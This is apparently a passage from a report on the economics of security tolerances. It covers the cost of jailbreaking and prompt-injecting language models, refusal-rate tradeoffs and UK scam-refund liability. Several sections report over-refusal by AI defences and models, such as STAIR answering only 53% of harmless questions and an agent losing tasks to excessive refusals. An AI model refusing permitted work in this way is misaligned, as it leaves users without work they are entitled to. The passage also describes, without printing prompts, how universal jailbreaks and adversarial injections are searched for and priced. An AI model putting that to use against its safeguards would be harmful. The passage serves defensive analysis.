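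| Model size (parameters) | Cheap attack: success within ten tries | Cheap attack: computing | Expensive attack: success within ten tries | Expensive attack: computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 8 | 99% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 94% | 23 | 73% | 400 |

The lower-compute attack succeeds almost as often on the larger model as on the smaller one, but needs nearly three times as much computing. The higher-compute attack needs 20 times as much computing on the larger model as on the smaller one. A company that tested only the higher-compute attack would conclude that the larger model was far safer, but attackers could use the lower-compute attack instead.

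Additional safety training also had mixed effects. In another model, it slightly increased the computing needed for the low-compute attack but raised the success rate of the high-compute attack from 36% to 67%. The computing needed for the low-compute attack on the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between types of harm. Harassment was among the best protected types and cybercrime among the worst, so an average over all types would mislead a company that worries mainly about cybercrime.

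Converting these figures to money makes the defences look much weaker. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed at most ten hours on one graphics processor to run the expensive attack on 200 harmful requests. If a processor costs $1 an hour to rent, that is at most 5 cents a request, or about 7 cents per success against the larger model. A defence that multiplies the attacker's cost by 20 achieves little if the attack still costs only a few cents. However, the models were small and open, and nobody was watching for attacks or closing accounts.

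Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, focus on this risk of detection. Each call to a protected model gives its owner another chance to notice the attacker, so they give less credit to a success that took many calls. A successful attack scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the most the attack may make. A failure scores zero. An attack that works on its first call therefore scores 1, and one that uses its whole allowance scores 0.8. On one model, an attack that revises its prompt up to 20 times had a success rate of 60% but a score of only 48%, while a single-call attack with a success rate of 61% kept its full score.

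The idea is sound, but Menon and Cheng chose the 0.2 themselves rather than deriving it from a measured detection rate. For the attack that revises its prompt, the score is exactly 80% of the success rate on all three models they tested, as if every success had used the full allowance. A company could instead base the penalty on its own logs. If it catches 1% of the remaining attackers at each call, 82% will get through 20 calls unnoticed, but only 8% will get through 250.

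### FAR.AI's price comparison

The most prominent attempt to put a price on jailbreaking commercial models comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each.

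They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and used software to combine them at random into 1,000 candidates. An experienced tester put together another 500. Each candidate was first tried on eight requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 more, and those that passed that round were tried on the full 72. Dropping weak candidates early kept the cost down, as it would for a real attacker. The table shows the results for July 2026.

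| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Average spend per jailbreak found | Universal jailbreaks among the tester's 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found | 0 |

These counts include any candidate that was universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, but the full report found no universal jailbreak for biology in either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

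The dollar figures depend heavily on the method. The announcement's price of $24 per jailbreak for Grok in the cyber domain is the total spend divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would pay to find and confirm just one jailbreak, counting near-copies as one. That estimate is $206 for the same model and domain. Across the domains where they found jailbreaks, it ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every method they tried.

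Where Timm and colleagues found no candidate that worked, they give a lower limit of about $14,200. They base it on a standard statistical rule that if none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. The limit applies only to an attacker who draws from the same pool of candidates. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it does not show which is stronger.

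These prices leave out skilled time, the work of building FAR.AI's software, and any lost accounts, so an attacker starting from nothing would pay more. Prices could also be lower than reported, because the study excluded attacks that adapt to a particular model, and its automated judge missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked. The study tested only conversations, not agents, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

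A universal jailbreak, like a fraud gang's tool, is a one-off cost. Someone who uses a $278 jailbreak for 1,000 harmful requests pays about 28 cents for each, plus the price of the answer. At that volume, the difference between a $58 jailbreak and a $278 one hardly matters. A company gains more by finding and blocking the jailbreak after ten uses, which raises the cost to about $28 a request.

The company's figures may also overstate how much its filter protects the public. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. If a model of similar ability costs $58 to jailbreak, some of the misuse that a better-defended model prevents will move to that one.

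### Making injections more expensive

Training can also make injection attacks harder. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. Chen, Peng and colleagues identified two weaknesses in Meta-SecAlign: it trained the model only on simple injections, and its training objective kept the model close to the undefended original even on inputs that contained an attack.

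SecPO uses adversarial training, making up to 240 attempts to find a strong injection for each example. It trains the model towards the answer the undefended version would have given without the injection. This target is therefore secure and as useful as the original model's answer to a clean input.

Chen and colleagues tested the result on 80 agent tasks and allowed the attacker up to 800 attempts per task. The first three rows of the table cover versions of the same open model, Qwen3.6-27B.

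| Target | Success rate | Mean cost of a successful attack | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 81.3% | $0.88 | $0.43 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | $5.92 | $2.56 |
| SecPO | 8.8% | $34.90 | $13.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | $8.64 | $1.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | $2.68 | $0.91 |

Meta-SecAlign barely lowered the attack success rate, but it made a successful attack nearly seven times as expensive. Attacks succeeded on seven of 80 tasks against SecPO and nine of 80 against GPT-5.5, but a success against SecPO cost four times as much.

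These costs leave out failed attacks, so they are lower than the cost per success defined above. If every failed attack used all 800 attempts, and each attempt cost the same as in a successful attack, the cost per success would be roughly $18 for Meta-SecAlign and $1,300 for SecPO, a ratio of more than 70 instead of about six. An attacker who gave up sooner would pay less per success, since half of the successes against SecPO took fewer than 100 attempts.

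The cost also depends on which AI models the attacker uses to write and judge the injections. Chen and colleagues released a version of the attack that uses cheaper models and costs less than $200 for all 80 tasks, even if every attempt fails. If it succeeded as often as the original, each success against SecPO would cost less than $29. Attack costs are falling, so the $34.90 figure is better for comparing defences than for predicting what an attack will cost in future.

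SecPO itself is cheap. Creating the strong injections took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors, and training Qwen on them took another seven hours on eight. At $3 per processor-hour, that is about $1,000, plus fees for the models that wrote and judged the injections. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary usefulness, but they don't consider the problem solved. In a larger set of tasks, 140 attacks still succeeded, and in 75 of them the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might never notice the attack.

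### When a filter is worth its refusals

A filter that makes few mistakes can refuse far more honest requests than malicious ones, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the honest ones. Each day it stops 95 malicious requests and refuses about 10,000 honest ones, or about 105 for every malicious request stopped. If each wrong refusal costs the company 5 cents, the filter saves money when the average malicious request would do more than about $5.26 of harm, not counting the cost of running the filter.

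The result is very sensitive to how common attacks are.

| Malicious requests a day | Honest refusals per attack stopped | Harm per attack at which the filter breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,053 | $52.63 |
| 100 | 105 | $5.26 |
| 1,000 | 11 | $0.53 |

The company also has to estimate the cost of a refusal. Most users will rephrase or drop the question, but a few will stop using the service. If a customer is worth $100 in future profit and one refusal in 2,000 drives a customer away, a refusal costs 5 cents on average. The cost will be much higher for a biologist or security researcher whose ordinary work keeps setting off the filter. Verifying who these customers are and relaxing the filter for them may save more than improving the filter for everybody.

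The break-even of $5.26 is an average for the whole filter, so a company can't use it to decide how strict the filter should be. If a stricter setting caught 99% of attacks but refused 0.5% of honest requests, it would stop four more attacks a day and refuse another 40,000 honest requests. Each additional attack stopped would cost $500. A company should choose that setting only if an average attack does more than $500 of harm. This calculation makes sense for spam or petty fraud but doesn't work for harms too large to average.

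The calculation also assumes that stopping a request prevents the harm, but an attacker can often rephrase a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. To prevent this, the company can act on accounts instead of single requests. If refusals fell at random, an honest user would have only about a one in a million chance of three or more in 20 requests, while an attacker would reach three almost at once. In practice refusals aren't random, and the biologist might reach three in a morning, so a person should review the account before the company closes it.

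### Refusal rates and computing costs in practice

Defences differ greatly in how often they refuse harmless requests. Miah and colleagues tested several on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The undefended model answered 93.0% of them in full and TRACE 93.3%, but STAIR, an earlier defence that, like TRACE, makes the model reason about safety, answered only 53.1%. Despite its extra refusals, STAIR was easier to jailbreak than TRACE, and attacks on it succeeded 31.4% of the time on average. These questions are much harder to judge than normal traffic, so a defence that refuses 7% of them might refuse very few ordinary requests.

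Measurements on real traffic are more useful for the calculation above. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen requests to its Claude models and the models' answers. In a 2025 paper, the company reported that the classifiers increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. In its 2026 paper on the successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, it reported a refusal rate of 0.05%.

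In the example with 100 malicious requests a day, refusals at the 2025 rate would cost about $20 per attack stopped, assuming the same 95% catch rate. At the 2026 rate, they would cost about $2.60. The extra computing could cost far more. If the service spends 1 cent answering each request, an overhead of 23.7% adds $23,700 a day, or about $250 per attack stopped. Cutting the overhead to 1% would reduce the computing cost per attack stopped to about $11.

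The newer classifiers save computing by running a light check on every exchange and a thorough one only on those that look suspicious, as Lee and colleagues did with network traffic. In a hypothetical service, running a thorough check on every request at a tenth of a cent each would cost $10,000 a day. Running a light check on every request at a thousandth of a cent each, and the thorough one only on the 1% that look suspicious, would cost $200 a day. The light check must be good at spotting attacks, because any request it lets through skips the thorough check.

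Defences that make the model reason before answering also delay its replies. TRACE added an average of 251 tokens, or pieces of text, to each turn of an ordinary conversation, and STAIR added 594. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, honest users would wait an extra 2.5 seconds per turn with TRACE and six seconds with STAIR. At $1 per million tokens, TRACE's reasoning would cost the example service about $2,500 a day, or $26 per attack stopped, which is five times the cost of the refusals.

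### How many injections to tolerate

For an agent, the company or its customer can work out the highest injection success rate worth accepting. One alternative to trusting the agent is to have a person approve its actions. If approval costs k per task, a share a of tasks contain an injection, and a successful injection costs L, then trusting the agent is cheaper as long as the success rate is below

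k/(aL).

This assumes that the person always spots the attack. Suppose approval costs 50 cents per task, one task in 10,000 contains an injection, and a successful injection would lose $50,000 in payments. Approval is then worth paying for only if more than 10% of injections succeed. If a successful injection would lose only $5,000, approval would not be worth paying for even if every injection succeeded. Restricting what the agent can spend may therefore achieve as much as training it to resist injections.

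The success rate in this comparison has to come from tests in which attackers try as hard as they will in practice. GPT-5.5 followed none of the ready-made injections in two of Chen and colleagues' test sets, but attacks succeeded on 11.3% of the tasks when the attacker had 800 attempts at each. An attacker gets many attempts at a shop's agent that reads thousands of similar pages, but far fewer at a private assistant that reads one person's email. With only 80 tasks, SecPO's measured rate of 8.8% is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 17%, so the test can't show whether SecPO meets a limit of 10%.

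Making an agent more secure can also make it less useful. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 followed 2.2% of the injections in a large set of realistic tasks, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. But on a separate set of 60 tasks without attacks, Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0%, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. They attribute much of this gap to excessive refusals.

If a completed task is worth $1 and one task in 1,000 contains an injection, Opus 5.0 is the better choice only when a successful injection costs more than about $700. An agent that summarises web pages will rarely lose its user that much, but one with access to a company's bank account easily could. The gap in usefulness is only eight tasks out of 60, so a company should measure both rates on its own work before choosing.

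## Where the cost rule fails, and how to keep a tolerance under review

If a company's calculation leaves out most of the harm, measuring its own error rates will not fix it. The rule so far has been to minimise the organisation's own expected cost, which works well for a shop that pays for its own chargebacks and suffers many small losses. The rule can give a bad answer when other people bear the loss, when one rare event could outweigh everything else, when the figures are guesses, or when attackers respond to the defence.

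### When somebody else bears the loss

According to the EBA (2025), customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost to credit-transfer fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024. Suppose a bank could spend €1 million to prevent €4 million of this fraud. Its customers would save €3.4 million but the bank would save only €600,000, so under the cost rule it would not spend the money.

Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, describe an early case involving disputed cash-machine withdrawals. American banks had to refund the customer or show that the customer was cheating. British banks generally got away with insisting that their system was secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to bank staff becoming careless because they knew nobody would take complaints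 seriously. They cite a principle from legal theory that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

Newer figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly than they first appear to. In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore sorts losses reported to the FBI by whether banks and other intermediaries usually have to pay. In 2023 people reported $628 million of losses from crimes where intermediaries pay and $11.5 billion from crimes where they don't, such as fake investments and fake invoices. But people whose bank refunds them have little reason to tell the FBI. The first total includes only $174 million of card and cheque fraud, while the Nilson Report's figures imply that card fraud alone cost about $14 billion in the United States in 2024.

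The trend is better evidence. Between 2021 and 2023, reported losses fell by 31% where intermediaries pay for them and rose by 72% where they don't. This fits Moore's argument that criminals move to the crimes that banks have the least reason to stop.

### Britain's test of moving liability

In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks and other payment firms to refund most victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The sending and receiving firms split each refund equally, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. They can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who took too little care, but neither exception applies if the customer's vulnerability contributed to the scam. Refunds were previously covered by a voluntary code, whose members refunded 68% of losses in 2023, while other firms refunded 17%.

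Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, compares the rule's first year with 2023. The value of scams sent over Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Scam losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, and the share that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

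The share of losses that firms refund affects whether preventing scams saves them money overall. Firms spent an estimated £31 million to £42 million more a year on prevention. At the old refund rate, preventing £73 million of scams would have saved them about £39 million, so the extra spending might not have paid for itself. At the new rate, it would save them about £47 million. At either rate, firms and customers together would save the full £73 million.

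The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and relied partly on differences between firms. Scam money as a share of all payments received fell by 52% to 94% at the five firms where it had been highest, and by at most 23% at the five where it had been lowest. One would expect this if liability works, but unusually high rates also tend to fall by themselves.

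The effect on friction is much less certain. Firms told Frontier Economics that they had added warnings, questions, delays and account freezes, mostly for riskier payments such as those to crypto exchanges. None gave comparable figures on how many legitimate payments they had held up. One provider said the share of customers completing a bank payment to a shop fell by about 10 percentage points after one firm made first-time payers use a card reader. The number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the rule's first year, but it might have grown faster with less friction.

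The table adds the less certain effects one at a time. Firms' costs, including claims handling, are £44 million to £56 million a year. The friction figure, £6 million to £25 million, is the regulator's estimate from before the rule took effect.

| What the calculation includes | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams that victims reported within six months, minus firms' costs | £17 million to £29 million |
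| Also an estimate for scams that victims report later | £35 million to £47 million |
| Also the whole rise in international scams, which the rule does not cover | −£4 million to £8 million |
| Also friction | −£29 million to £2 million |

Frontier Economics did not put a value on friction, and it thinks the overall benefit is probably positive because scams would have grown without the rule. The table also leaves out distress, and 85% of surveyed victims reported lasting effects. On the third row's assumptions, there were about 31,300 fewer scams a year. Even the worst figure in the table would become a gain if preventing a scam were worth more than about £930 on top of the money saved.

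The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence that refunds made customers reckless, as some people had predicted they would. But the first year was a weak test, because only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025.

Critics quoted in Payment Expert's *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’* (2026) object that the rule does not stop scams. About two-thirds of these scams begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). If a platform can remove a fake advertisement more cheaply than banks can stop the resulting payments, the principle that Anderson and Moore cite would put some of the liability on the platform.

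An organisation can count other people's losses in full when it compares defences, without waiting for a regulator and even if it would not have to pay for those losses. The bank in the first example would then compare €1 million with €4 million and buy the defence.

### When one rare loss outweighs the average

Two policies can have the same expected loss but very different risks of ruin. Suppose a company with $20 million in reserves can either accept about 10,000 frauds a year, averaging $100 each, or stop them with an automated payment system that an attacker might take over. The second policy has a 1% chance each year of a $100 million loss.

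| | Many small frauds | One rare loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Loss in a typical year | About $1 million | Nothing |
| Chance of ruin within a year | Practically none | 1% |
| Chance of ruin within ten years | Practically none | 9.6% |
| Chance of ruin within 20 years | Practically none | 18% |

The cost rule treats these policies as equal. Experience can be even more misleading, since the second policy has a 90% chance of costing nothing for ten years.

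One remedy is to cap the loss. If the system could not send more than $10 million without human approval, and staff would then notice the attack, the expected loss would fall by $900,000 a year, to $100,000. The cap is worth more than that average saving because it also prevents one attack from ruining the company. A cap on liability, by contrast, only changes who bears the loss. Britain's £85,000 limit covers more than 95% of the value of reimbursable scams, but victims bear the rest unless their bank chooses to pay it.

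Insurance replaces a rare large loss with a regular premium. The company might sensibly pay $1.3 million a year to insure against an expected loss of $1 million. But insurers dislike risks that hit many clients at once. Anderson and Moore give this as one reason the cyber-insurance market was still small in the mid-2000s. If 1,000 clients each have an independent 1% chance of a loss, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If they all depend on the same vulnerable software, it may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 in a week.

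A company can also set an absolute limit. It might reject any option with more than a 0.1% annual chance of a loss it could not survive, then choose the cheapest of the rest. The company cannot tell from its own record whether an option meets the limit, because ten years without a disaster are consistent with an annual chance as high as 26%. It has to test the safeguards directly, for example by trying to send more than the cap allows.

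### Whether some misuse should have no accepted rate

Some argue that no rate of misuse is acceptable when the misuse could kill many people. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of such red lines in AI to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. A shop can trade fraud against sales because it mostly risks its own money, but the victims of a biological attack never agreed to the risk, and nobody could compensate them. A company that writes down an acceptable rate might also treat it as a budget it is entitled to use.

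Releasing any capable model means accepting some rate of misuse, because no safeguard is perfect. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to make that rate explicit. For each way of misusing a model, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They then adjust the result for how the company releases the model. Restricted access gives a lower figure than public access, and publishing the model's parameters can give a higher one, since anyone can then remove the safeguards.

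Anterola and colleagues could put a number on this for cyberattacks, though many of their inputs were only illustrative. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin for them to do the same.

Most developers do not state the rate they accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that they usually set thresholds for a model's capabilities, not for the likelihood and severity of harm. Treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad does not help either. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe then seems to make the severity infinite. A release with a one in ten chance of catastrophe and a release with a one in a billion chance would have the same infinite expected loss, so a company could not use this to tell which was safer.

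The two views are easier to reconcile if the absolute limit applies to the company's own actions. A company can refuse to help with a weapon of mass destruction under any circumstances, and refuse to weaken a safeguard for revenue. It still needs to estimate how often its safeguards fail to decide whether to release the model. If nobody can defend an estimate, the company cannot use the cost rule to justify a release.

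### When the inputs are guesses

Ordinary decisions can also depend on poor estimates. Suppose a defence costs $200,000 a year, including friction, and stops 90% of attacks that would each cost $5,000. The company expects 100 attacks a year, but the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000.

| Attacks per year | Loss prevented | Effect of buying the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $45,000 | $155,000 worse off |
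| 100 | $450,000 | $250,000 better off |
| 1,000 | $4.5 million | $4.3 million better off |

Errors this large are plausible. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. The two figures measure different things, but a company that used one in place of the other would be off by a factor of about 30.

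A sensitivity analysis shows which guesses could change the decision. For each input, the company writes down a plausible range and the break-even value, where the decision would change if the other inputs stayed at their best estimates.

| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 100 | 10 to 1,000 | 44 |
| Loss per attack | $5,000 | $4,000 to $7,000 | $2,222 |
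| Share of attacks stopped | 90% | 70% to 95% | 40% |

The number of attacks is the only estimate whose range includes its break-even point, so the company should spend its time on that one. It only needs enough evidence to tell whether there are more or fewer than 44 attacks a year. If it can't find out, it should compare the cost of each mistake. Buying the defence unnecessarily wastes up to $155,000 a year, while going without it could cost $4.3 million. Even if the company thought there was a 96% chance of ten attacks and only a 4% chance of 1,000, buying the defence would be slightly better on average.

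This reasoning can justify almost any defence if somebody imagines enough attacks. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why such defences are hard to remove. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. So nobody can refute the claim that a defence is necessary, because that would require showing that a system is secure without it. Herley used a six-character password at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that such a password is unsafe.

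As a result, new evidence can add defences to the list but never remove them, and people rank them by comparing assumptions. A company can avoid this by replacing claims like "We need this check", which are impossible to refute, with claims that state an amount and a deadline, such as "Without this check, we will lose at least $100,000 more in the next six months." It could test that claim by switching off the check for a random half of its customers and comparing the two groups. It should not run this test where a single failure could be disastrous.

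### When a low attack rate is misleading

A test like this measures the attacks a defence stops, but not those it deters. Attackers who have already given up will stay away if they don't know that the company has switched off the check for half of its customers. To measure deterrence, the company would have to relax the check openly, perhaps for one product, and wait for attackers to notice.

There are several possible reasons for a low attack rate, and they call for different responses.

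| Reason for the low rate | What it means for the defence | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The attack does not pay | The company may not need it | Recalculate the attacker's profit |
| The defence deters attackers | Attacks would return without it | Relax it openly for one product |
| Attacks go undetected | It is weaker than it looks | Plant test attacks and check random cases by hand |
| Attackers have moved elsewhere | It may only have shifted the loss | Count losses in neighbouring channels |

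The first reason is more common than people tend to assume. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out that an attacker has to find profitable victims among many unprofitable ones. Suppose one person in 100 is profitable, and an attacker has clues for selecting victims that make 90% of those selected profitable. If only one person in 100,000 were profitable, the same clues would make less than 1% of those selected profitable. (The paper gives 0.09%, but Bayes' theorem gives about 0.9%.) A technically easy attack may therefore not happen until someone finds a cheaper way to identify victims.

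A company can roughly estimate how many attacks it misses by planting some of its own. If staff plant 50 and the monitoring system catches 30, it detects about 60%, so 12 detected real attacks suggest a true total of about 20. Real attackers may be better at hiding, in which case the total is higher.

Scammers in Britain may have switched to other kinds of payment, much as card thieves changed their methods when chips made fraud in shops harder. Between 2023 and 2025, losses to international scams rose from £21 million to £60 million, and scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. The refund rule covers neither, but crypto scams were already growing before the rule, and Frontier Economics could not say how much of either increase the rule caused.

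### Writing the tolerance down

Because costs, guesses and attackers all change, an organisation should write down its tolerance and the conditions for changing it. It should first define the measure, including its denominator. Frontier Economics' refund rate of 65% is a share of all confirmed scam losses. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports 88% for scams that qualify for a refund, and its announcement about the evaluation gives 97% for claims within the rule's scope. A bank that promised to "refund 90% of losses" could meet or miss its target depending on the definition.

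The date of the figures matters too. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised scam losses rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, whereas Frontier Economics had found a fall. The newer figures come from the banks' trade body, UK Finance, which counts scams when banks close the claims and includes scams outside the rule. Frontier Economics counts scams when they happen. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so some of the scams counted in 2026 may predate the rule. But this delay explains less of the difference as time passes, and scams may really have increased since Frontier Economics' data ended in 2025.

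A written tolerance should also specify the limit, who bears the loss, who may change the limit, which events force a review, and how to respond to a breach. For example, an online shop might receive 100,000 orders a month at $100 each, of which about 100 are fraudulent, a fraud rate of 10 basis points. Each fraud costs $100, made up of $60 for the goods, $20 for the chargeback and $20 for the cardholder's time, which the shop counts even though it doesn't pay for it.

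Having staff review risky orders would cost $9,000 a month, including friction, and stop 60% of the remaining fraud. The reviews are worthwhile when that fraud costs more than $15,000 a month, or 15 basis points, so the shop makes that its limit.

| Part of the tolerance | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Value of fraudulent orders divided by the value of all completed orders, by date of order. Final after 90 days, with a weekly forecast from chargebacks so far |
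| Limit | 15 basis points a month, with a warning at 13. At most 0.5% of honest orders refused, estimated from a holdout. At most $2,000 a day in unreviewed orders from one customer, device or address |
| Who bears the loss | The shop pays for goods and chargebacks. Cardholders lose time, counted at $20 per fraud |
| Who may change it | The fraud manager may tighten checks for up to a week. Only the finance director and the head of customer service, acting together, may change the limits |
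| Events that force a review | The end of each quarter, a warning, a new payment method, a new product that thieves can easily resell, a halving of the attacker's estimated costs, or a fraud rate below 5 basis points for three months |
| Response to a breach | Start staff reviews the same day, identify the cause within a week, and recalculate the costs within a month. Nobody may raise a limit merely to end a breach |

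The warning level allows for random variation. If frauds were independent, a shop that averages 100 a month would rarely see more than 130. But one gang may place dozens of orders, so the first step after a warning is to check whether the extra frauds are connected. If they are, blocking one device or address may cost much less than reviewing everyone's orders.

The shop also reviews its tolerance when fraud is unusually low. A rate below 5 basis points might mean that thieves have lost interest, that the shop is refusing too many honest customers, or that it is missing fraud. If thieves have lost interest, the shop may be able to save money by removing a check.
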